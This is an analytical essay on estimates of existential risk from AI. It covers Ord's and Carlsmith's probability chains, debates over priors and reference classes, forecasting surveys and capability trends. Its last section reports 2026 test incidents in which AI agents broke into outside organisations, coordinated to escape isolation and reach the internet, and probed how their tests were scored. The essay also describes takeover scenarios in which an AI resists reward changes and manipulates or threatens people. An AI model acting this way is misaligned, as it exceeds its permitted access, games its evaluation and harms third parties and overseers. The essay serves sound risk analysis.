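In the interview, Ord described a different starting point that uses no record. From his reading of expert opinion, he put the chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives this century at about 50%. He then asked how likely people would be to lose control of their future if it did. Before examining that question closely, he thought any answer between 5% and 95% was reasonable. Multiplying by 50% gives a starting risk between 2.5% and 47.5% for the century. His own answer of 20% is in the lower part of the 5% to 95% range and gives his estimate of one in ten.

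Ord presents this as ordinary Bayesian reasoning. He thinks the demand to start with a low probability and wait for proof is a social custom of scientific debate, not part of rationality itself. To him it makes sense only as a guard against false positives and biased researchers. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he told Wiblin and colleagues.

Wiblin supported him, arguing that it is quite a strong claim to be 95% confident that a powerful system will be safe when nobody has built it or knows how it will work. Koehler thought it could sound just as strong to claim the opposite, that there is a substantial chance that everyone will die, or that things will go completely wrong, because of something people do themselves and nearly everyone wants to avoid.

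Neither side can settle the argument by calling the other's claim strange. Either "AI will take control" or "AI will not take control" must be true, but they needn't be equally likely. A new bridge will either collapse or stand, and engineers don't start at 50% because they know how many other bridges have fared. AI has no such record, which is why Ord's range is wide. A sceptic can argue that catastrophe is a specific outcome that needs many things to go wrong, whereas there are countless ways for it not to happen. People who share Ord's worry would reply that safety is the specific outcome, because it needs many things to go right.

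Ord's account of scepticism allows a low prior where people are prone to false alarms or bias, and MacAskill argues that predictions about the importance of one's own time are such an area. Requiring more evidence there helps correct for unreliable judgement, but the correction should match the size of the error. If forecasters tend to exaggerate a danger fivefold, dividing their estimates by five is sensible, and starting at 1 in 10,000 would need a separate argument.

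A prior is also different from a burden of proof. A court acquits a defendant it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, because wrongful convictions are so bad, but it still thinks the defendant is probably guilty. Similarly, governments may reasonably want strong evidence before they restrict an industry, even if they agree that the risk is 2% or 10%.

### The argument that no reference class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of probability estimates of AI catastrophe in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that forecasters may enjoy making such estimates as an academic activity and that companies may find them helpful. But they think a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom to those people, and that a number without a method behind it can't provide that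 justification. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence.

They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. Inductive estimates use past cases, deductive ones use a reliable model of how things work, and subjective ones use personal judgement.

The difficulty with inductive estimates is choosing a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor note that past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for business. Political events are harder to classify. They quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on whether Greece might leave the euro. Such an exit could be compared with failed negotiations in general, countries leaving international agreements,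 or forced currency conversions.

They think extinction from AI is far beyond even that. They find that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths don't bear on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate asteroid risk well because they have observed thousands of small impacts. Size and frequency follow a pattern, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global disaster. Attempts to model AI in a similar way, for example by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, rest on much less certain assumptions and don't cover loss of control.

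That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking a forecaster's past accuracy fails for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. The second overestimates every event rarer than that, sometimes enormously. When the two judge different sets of events, showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. If they judged the same events, around 100,000 would be enough, which is still far too many for any forecasting tournament.

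They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event happens after they gave it a probability of zero, so those who are unsure how small a probability should be have a reason to choose a higher one.

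Their criticism of reference classes is largely convincing, and the figures above support it. The species comparison comes closer to the question of control than the classes they reject, but its estimates range from 1% to nearly 100%. Their argument doesn't favour low numbers, though. If no class fits, then 1 in 10,000 is as unfounded as 1 in 10, and a government that ignores the risk is also acting on a guess. The biases they describe are a reason to suspect overestimation but don't show how large it is, and by their own account of tail risks, it can't be measured from track records.

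Other areas of policy face a milder form of the same problem. Ord gave the example of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, citing a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more depends almost entirely on the shape of the prior distribution that researchers choose, because the data don't constrain it. Some people concluded that the alarming figures were just assumptions, but Ord found it more alarming that the data didn't rule them out. Climate scientists can at least use physics to estimate the middle of the range, while nobody has an equivalent for AI.

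It seems reasonable to use a range as the starting probability. The extremes are the easiest to drop, because the figures of 36% and 55% come from a formula with almost no data in it, and 1 in 10,000 requires near certainty that AI resembles a natural hazard. Most of the remaining methods that are at all relevant give between 1 in 1,000, from a long list of technologies, and 1 in 20, from Ord's count by people, which still differ by a factor of fifty.

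### How much evidence each starting point requires

The table below gives the likelihood ratio needed to move each starting probability to one in ten. The last column converts that ratio into MacAskill's unit, the number of independent pieces of evidence needed if each has a ratio of 3. Each piece is about as strong as a single well-run trial that just reaches significance.

| Starting probability | Where it comes from | Ratio needed to reach 1 in 10 | Pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 |
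|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Ord's natural total | 1,100 | 7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | Rule of succession, 2,000 centuries | 220 | 5 |
| 1 in 870 | Likely limit on natural extinction | 97 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | Rule of succession, 100 technologies | 11 | 3 |
| 1 in 20 | Rule of succession, counting people | 2.1 | 1 |

Arguments about AI can give a ratio of 1,100 only if equally convincing arguments would hardly ever appear for a harmless technology. If they would appear for one harmless technology in a hundred, the ratio is at most 100, however persuasive the arguments seem. MacAskill makes a similar calculation about whether people live at the hinge of history, meaning its most influential time. If only one century in the past 10,000 years gave its inhabitants strong-seeming evidence that they did, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% and the ratio is at most 100. He calls that estimate conservative,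 and his list of candidate periods includes the births of several religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars.

Ten such centuries would make the ratio at most 10. A ratio of 10 would raise a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 870 to about 1 in 90, and 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11. These results are only a guide, because false alarms about historic importance differ somewhat from false alarms about extinction. But they show that anyone who starts at 1 in 10,000 and reaches one in ten is claiming an extremely low rate of false alarms.

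Ord writes in *The Precipice* that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 is not so far from his 1 in 10, since it doesn't take all that much evidence to close the gap. The evidence would have to be 11 times more probable if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. A positive result on a medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 8% of healthy people is slightly stronger than that, so such evidence is common in areas where people can run tests. It is harder to get for AI, where most of the evidence consists of arguments with an unknown false-alarm rate. Ord is right that the two estimates are close in this sense, but this also makes his own figure fragile, because equally strong evidence that AI is safe would take someone from 1 in 10 back to 1 in 100.

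## How to break a one-in-ten estimate into steps

Ord got 1 in 10 by multiplying two probabilities, neither of them small. Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and got about 5%. Readers can check both calculations by hand and see which steps a sceptic would have to reject to get an estimate near 1 in 10,000.

### Ord's two factors

Ord's first factor is a 50% chance, taken from expert opinion, that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive this century. His second is a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does.

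One in two is a fair reading of expert opinion, although experts' answers change a lot with the wording of the question. In a survey that Ord cites, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others in the same survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date was 2138. Ord's century ends around 2120, between the two dates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public also give about 50%.

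Most of the dispute is about the 20%. Ord supports it partly by comparing humans with orangutans, whose future depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Ord also relies on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. He said in the interview that the people working on this find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. Their testimony is useful, but people who expected the problem to be easy would have been less likely to work on it.

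His remaining reason is that a capable agent would resist control. The book's example is an AI that learns by reinforcement and acts to earn as much reward as it can. It would try to stop people from changing what it gets rewarded for, because it would then get less of the reward it currently aims for. It would also seek more computers, money and human helpers, because these are useful for almost any goal.

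Such an AI could gain power without a robot body. Ord observes that Hitler and Stalin each came to control a large part of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating other people. An AI could spread to millions of poorly secured computers and pay, threaten or entice people into acting for it. He imagines it building a criminal underworld until it had the power of a state.

Ord doubts that clearer danger would deter people from switching the system on as much as it should, even though nearly everyone would want to avoid a catastrophe. Governments built nuclear arsenals knowing how destructive they were, and some strategists counted the threat of mutual destruction as an advantage. Developers will also disagree about the danger. If their honest estimates run from 2% to 50%, the developers who estimate 2% will go ahead.

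These reasons make a tiny probability hard to defend, but they don't favour 20% over 5% or 40%. Ord says in the book that his probabilities "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in its chapters. He chose 20% by judgement from the wide range he had thought reasonable before looking closely.

### Which outcomes the 20% covers

Ord described the other 80% as the chance that humanity survives the transition still in charge of its future, and the 10% total as the chance of losing control "in a negative way". Neither description covers an outcome in which people lose control but the AI treats them well. He allows for this in the book, writing that humanity might be lucky and get a good or decent future under such a system, or might be stuck forever with a deeply flawed one.

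If the 80% includes the lucky cases, it isn't the chance of staying in charge, and if the 20% includes them, it overstates the chance of catastrophe. He also writes of a future at the mercy of how a small number of people set up the system, so it is unclear whether he would count a group that seizes power with an obedient AI. His label, "unaligned AI", suggests he wouldn't.

Carlsmith is more explicit than Ord. He leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people power, and he puts a 95% probability on losing control to AI being an existential catastrophe. Applying that 95% to Ord's figure would lower it only from 10% to 9.5%. The ambiguity in Ord's figure therefore matters much less than the unknown share of his catastrophes that end in extinction.

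### Ord's later statements

Ord returned to the estimate in February 2024, in *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of them had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He saw large changes in both directions for AI risk.

When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to beat an opponent and learned nothing about human values. Language models learn from something like a trillion words of human writing, which is full of people judging one another's actions. They also aren't agents by default, so the book's scenario of an agent pursuing its reward against human resistance doesn't apply to them directly, though Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of them. He now thought the difficulty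 had shifted from getting an AI to know what people value to getting it to care.

He thought the race between the world's largest companies was bad because it would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop, but he welcomed the sudden interest of governments.

In a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said. He called the way language models had turned out a gift, and said such accidents had affected safety more than any deliberate steering. But he had also seen evidence that AI companies would cut corners to win.

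When Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord again in July 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He thought self-improving AI would probably not cause an explosive rise in intelligence, though he found that outcome credible. He favoured a moratorium on superintelligence and gave no new figure for the risk.

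The 2038 median implies an even chance of such AI by that year, so the chance by 2120 must be well above the one half used in the old calculation. Suppose it is 90%. Keeping the 20% chance of catastrophe given such AI then raises the total to 18%, while keeping the total at 10% lowers that chance to 11%. Both results are within the factor of 3 that Ord allowed in the book, so his recent statements are consistent with the old total but no longer support the old calculation.

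### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for research on AI risk. The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. They understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

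He chose 2070 as the deadline because many readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
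| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit every premise.

He put incentives at 80% rather than higher because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work, with nothing needing to plan in the relevant sense. He found the 40% for the alignment premise the hardest figure to think about. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, but a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with that, and ordinary testing should catch many problems.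 A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he considers that a fairly specific behaviour, and people will be looking for it.

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents before one on that scale, and strong incentives to prevent it. He still gives this step 65%, because some of the many developers will be less careful than others and competition will push the careful ones to keep up. Going from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent defeat of humanity is a much bigger step. He gives it 40%, because governments might ban certain systems after a bad enough incident, as several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. He gives the final step 95% but says he hasn't thought much about it.

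Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to the arrival of APS systems, 35% to alignment being much harder than building dangerous but attractive systems, and 20% to catastrophe following from that. The product is 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise result. When he used low and high figures for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

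In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say which premises had changed. The first two could account for nearly all of the increase, because setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%.

Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% differ less than they appear to, because Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and he notes that a later date would raise it. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 7.9% given that APS systems become possible, while Ord's was 20% given AI that outperforms humans. But they agree partly because they share sources. Carlsmith borrows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and cites his book, so their estimates are not independent.

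### Where the orders of magnitude come from

Carlsmith's six probabilities are all at least 40%. Their typical size (the geometric mean) is 61%, and they multiply to about 5%. Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000. For Carlsmith's product to be that low, the typical probability would have to be about 22%, or one of the 40% premises would have to fall to about 1 in 1,300 with the others unchanged. In Ord's chain, the chance of catastrophe given very capable AI would have to fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 5,000.

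Neither Ord's calculation nor Carlsmith's uses the natural extinction rate. Nobody has measured anything that raises that rate a thousandfold, and neither of them claims otherwise. Their estimates are about a thousand times higher than the natural rate because they ask a different question, about a new kind of system, and give each part of it a middling probability. People give such probabilities when they can see reasons on both sides and have little data.

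Even someone who knew nothing and put 50% on each of Carlsmith's six premises would get 1.6%, about 160 times Ord's total for natural risks. Putting 50% on each of Ord's two factors would give 25%. The answer depends on how many steps a person splits the question into, which is a serious weakness in the method. This also supports the complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that multiplying judgements doesn't turn them into measurements.

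Breaking the estimate into steps at least shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of natural extinction but rejects a 1 in 10 risk of AI catastrophe has to say which step is much less likely than it looks, and readers can then examine the evidence for each step separately.

### How sure a sceptic has to be

A sceptic may doubt the whole line of reasoning rather than a particular step, as people rightly doubt most clever arguments for startling conclusions. The calculation can include this doubt too.

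Suppose very capable AI does arrive. Let *w* be the probability that the argument for danger is sound. If it is sound, take the risk to be Ord's 20%. If it isn't, take the risk to be zero. The total is then

0.2 × *w*,

and a total of 1 in 1,000 requires a *w* of 0.5%. The sceptic has to be 99.5% sure that the argument fails. Using 1 in 10,000 instead of zero for the case where it fails changes *w* only to 0.45%.

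| Probability that the argument is sound | Risk if such AI arrives | Risk this century, with a 50% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A sceptic who also doubts that the AI will arrive can be a little less certain that the argument fails. With a 50% chance of arrival, 99% confidence is enough to put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 over the century.

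That much confidence is sometimes reasonable. Physicists are far more than 99.5% sure that the next design for a perpetual-motion machine won't work, because the machine would violate a law they have tested for more than a century. There is no such law about AI. A track record might also justify that confidence, if enough equally good arguments for catastrophe had turned out to be wrong. By the rule of succession, *w* would be 0.5% after 198 failures and no successes. After only ten failures, *w* would be 1 in 12, and the risk would be 1.7% if such AI arrives. Nobody has compiled a proper list, but it is hard to think of 198 arguments about a new technology that were as well developed as this one.

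The calculation has a flaw that supports the sceptic's case. It would give any alarming argument, however silly, a share of the total in proportion to the size of the disaster it predicts. Even a *w* of 0.5% is generous for most predictions of catastrophe. The table is therefore useful only after someone has assessed the quality of the argument.

Another flaw, which makes the sceptic's position harder, is that Ord's 20% already includes his own doubts. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he has a broad range in mind for the true risk and takes the average. A person could reach 20% by thinking that the argument has a 40% chance of being sound and that the risk is 50% if it is. The sceptic would then need a *w* of 0.2%, not 0.5%. Someone can also have an average of 10% while thinking the danger is probably small, for example if they are 75% sure the risk is 1% and 25% sure it is 37%.

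### A sceptical chain

A critical review of *The Precipice* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, uses the same method to reach a far lower number. The reviewer multiplies four steps:

- AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything arrives this century (50%)
- it gains the power to take over (10%)
- it has a reason to do so (10%)
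- it kills everyone or keeps control for good (10%)

The product is 1 in 2,000, or 200 times less than Ord's estimate.

The reviewer gives a reason for each 10%. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, and they used social skills to take over existing organisations. A system without a body might lack those skills. People often settle for a good enough outcome, so an AI need not pursue its goals without limit. Engineers might build the first such AI by simulating a human brain, and could then raise it much as parents raise children. An AI that had taken over could still change its values, as people do, so its rule need not be permanent.

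These are sensible doubts, but the factor of 200 comes entirely from turning the word "unlikely" into 10% three times. If the reviewer had used 30%, the answer would have been 1.4%. The 10% for the last step is the hardest to accept, because a system strong enough to take the world from eight billion people could probably keep it. One commenter put that step at 99%, which alone would raise the reviewer's answer to about 1 in 200.

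The same commenter thought future AI might be better than people at whatever mental skill lets an agent dominate others, whether or not that skill is intelligence. He then worked out two estimates of his own in one comment. He got about 1.2% by imagining a single AI that gains a decisive lead, and 8% by imagining many AI systems that might act together, which he thought more realistic. The second estimate is almost seven times the first because he described the danger differently.

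Parts of the review are also outdated. It treated the limits of deep learning in 2020, such as poor performance on tasks without a clear score, as reasons to doubt that current methods could lead to general AI. The commenter added in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had already overcome the difficulty with such tasks.

The reviewer warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously and was more interested in the method. Ord's book gives a figure for AI without deriving it, which makes the figure hard to criticise. A chain of explicit steps, even a bad one, lets readers find the number they disagree with, as the commenter did.

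### Thorstad's doubts about abstract argument

Both chains depend on the idea that capable AI agents would seek power, which some researchers have tried to prove mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these proofs. His main examples are a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Both models are meant to show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference.

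If Thorstad is right, nobody should treat it as proven that AI will seek power, but Ord and Carlsmith didn't. Carlsmith says he tried to avoid models of agents that maximise a mathematical function, and he put the chance of a system that would do serious damage at 65% rather than 100%. Removing the proofs should lower the confidence of anyone who relied on them, but it barely affects the informal argument that power is useful for most goals.

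Thorstad's scepticism extends beyond the theorems. In the Bio(un)ethical podcast interview *David Thorstad*, he discussed ways in which people overestimate existential risk. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a participant names him as especially conservative about how much abstract theory can establish without more directly relevant data. People this conservative may doubt that abstract arguments provide any evidence at all.

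Even if this position is correct, it doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 10,000. An argument that carries no evidence doesn't change a person's starting probability, and for AI the defensible starting points ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. To go lower, the sceptic needs evidence that AI is safe, or a reason to prefer the natural extinction rate as a starting point.

### Vivid stories

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable, yet people often find the detailed version easier to believe. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A chain of premises about AI is like a detailed story, and a reader who agrees with each step may assign each one too high a probability.

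Small errors in each step multiply. A person who overstates each of six probabilities by a quarter, for example by saying 50% where 40% was right, ends up with a final estimate almost four times too high. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the related argument that fanciful, detailed doomsday scenarios are not evidence. It cites Philip Tetlock's research to claim that experts overestimate the risks in their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy over longer periods. Both would be reasons to doubt a forecast for 2070, though the loss of accuracy could make an estimate either too high or too low.

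Carlsmith had some of these doubts himself. His scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. He also notes that he mostly discusses AI with friends and colleagues, most of whom already worry about it. He says he tried to adjust his numbers for both problems, but only hazily.

He has a partial defence, because his 5% covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, and others are possible. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. If he has judged the six premises correctly, these other routes make his estimate a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI.

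### Soares's opposite objection

Some readers thought 5% was far too low. One of them commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith first posted the report for discussion, that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to the commenter.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had a similar reaction and estimated the probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he gives the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks 77% is probably a little low, because he may not have allowed for what he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

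It is a fallacy to split a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and treat the small product as a discovery. One mistake is to estimate the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard. If it is hard, each of three bad steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 9%. But if the first bad step happens, control is probably hard, so the next step becomes much more likely. The chance of all three is actually 26%.

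Carlsmith accepts that this can happen, and that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the total. He replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events really do need many conditions. He used a three-premise version to test whether having more premises had biased his estimate downward. The result was no higher, although he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

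Soares also prefers to ask what must go right to avoid a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's, in which any one of several failures is enough. The choice of approach can greatly change the estimate. With five conditions, each 80% likely to be met, the probability of catastrophe is 33% if catastrophe requires all five and 67% if safety does.

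*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint, that asking how to avoid a catastrophe by some date biases people towards low estimates. The reviewer thinks people should instead ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith did restate his argument as a series of ways things could turn out fine, and got about a 95% chance that they would. But he kept the same steps and subtracted each probability from 100%, so the result had to agree with his first estimate. This checks his arithmetic but doesn't test whether dividing the problem another way would give a different answer.

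No way of dividing the estimate into steps is neutral. The conjunctive version fits the early part of the chain well, because people can't lose control of systems that nobody has built. It fits less well later in the chain, when many companies may run many systems over decades and a single failure to contain one might be enough. But Carlsmith expects people to learn from failures and correct them, so safety doesn't require every system to behave from the start.

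The bias can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith and Soares, since they gave probabilities for the same three premises. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the systems will exist by 2070, 2.7 on how hard the systems are to align, and almost 5 on whether misaligned systems would then take over.

The last factor reflects a disagreement about how suddenly dangerous abilities will appear. Soares thinks an AI that reasons well enough could design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once, and that getting 90% of the way to such a design wouldn't give it 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. He also finds it harder to describe how a takeover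 would happen without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or an unlimited ability to hack computers. If abilities grow gradually, people will see smaller failures first and have time to react, which is the main reason his figure for the takeover step isn't closer to Soares's 95%.

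## How to test each step against the evidence

Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come before any large one. Several became public in 2026, and AI companies reacted to them, so readers can now compare parts of his and Ord's arguments with real events. Each event should change an estimate only by its likelihood ratio, so a frightening incident that would probably have happened whether or not the argument was right should change it very little.

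### AI that outperforms humans

If AI that outperforms humans is likely this century, the dates experts forecast for it should get closer as the years pass, and AI systems should complete longer and harder tasks. If it is unlikely, the forecast dates should keep moving back, so that they stay about as far away as before.

Ord cites the first in a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which still asks some researchers about all tasks and others about all occupations. The group published the fourth round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main results.

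| Year of survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for all tasks came 19 years closer in eight years. If researchers had kept it 45 years away, it would have moved later, to 2069.

The survey has several weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It collected them in December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old at publication. It thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it.

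The 56-year gap between the two columns is also hard to explain, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do every job. At least one of the two dates must be badly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters a more precise question. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

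The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 75% gives roughly a 60% chance by 2065. This is close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070, though that estimate was for a less demanding kind of system.

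Public forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026, forecasts on the website Metaculus gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers found that 22.3% think AGI already exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the answers show how much such judgments depend on what people mean by AGI.

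Forecasters also change their minds with the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the research group AI Futures, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The group's August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved them slightly earlier still. According to the first post, an average can also move just because different people answered. That could explain some of the change in the AI Impacts survey.

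The Forecasting Research Institute partly checked this by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A trend in what systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a system can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

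When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the median expert expected over eight months had already happened. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave an even chance by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace it would pass eight hours around the end of 2026 and a working month of 160 hours in the spring of 2028.

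There are good reasons not to extend the line that far. METR says its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The tasks are all in software, and in many jobs one failure in five would be unacceptable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a strong result on a reasoning test does not show that a system can plan and act reliably. They also say a system may be excellent at mathematics or software and still have little influence beyond the place where people use it.

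Even so, the trend and the forecasts together are much more probable if very capable AI is coming this century than if it isn't. Someone who started at Ord's 50% could reasonably be at 80% or 90% now. Moving from 50% to 90% takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but it raises Ord's total only to 18%. Certainty that the AI will arrive would raise it only to 20%.

The same is true for a sceptic, whose total of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 1 in 5,600. Progress in AI can therefore at most double either estimate, so it can't account for the thousandfold difference between them.

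Progress could matter indirectly. If very capable AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2100, people will have 60 fewer years to learn how to control it. But that is an argument for raising the estimated chance of catastrophe given arrival, and it needs evidence about control.

### Systems that act against their developers' intentions

If it is hard to give AI systems the intended goals, we would expect agents from more than one company to take unauthorised actions, and better training would not easily stop them. If it is easy, we would expect such behaviour to be rare, have a simple cause, and disappear once developers fix that cause.

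In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test had not known about the break-in. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and that OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

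METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April.

These events could have innocent explanations. Anthropic described its tests as misconfigured, meaning that the agents could reach systems that should have been out of bounds. The OpenAI agents were being tested on their ability to break into computers, and they applied that skill to the wrong target. METR also found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting power over people.

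The misconfiguration explains how agents could reach outside systems, but not why they did. The scoring explains why, but this is only partly reassuring, because Ord's example of a dangerous AI was an agent that acts to earn as much reward as it can. An agent that breaks into another company to learn about its score is a mild version of that. Ord's argument also requires the agent to resist people who try to stop it, but the published findings on these incidents focus on the score.

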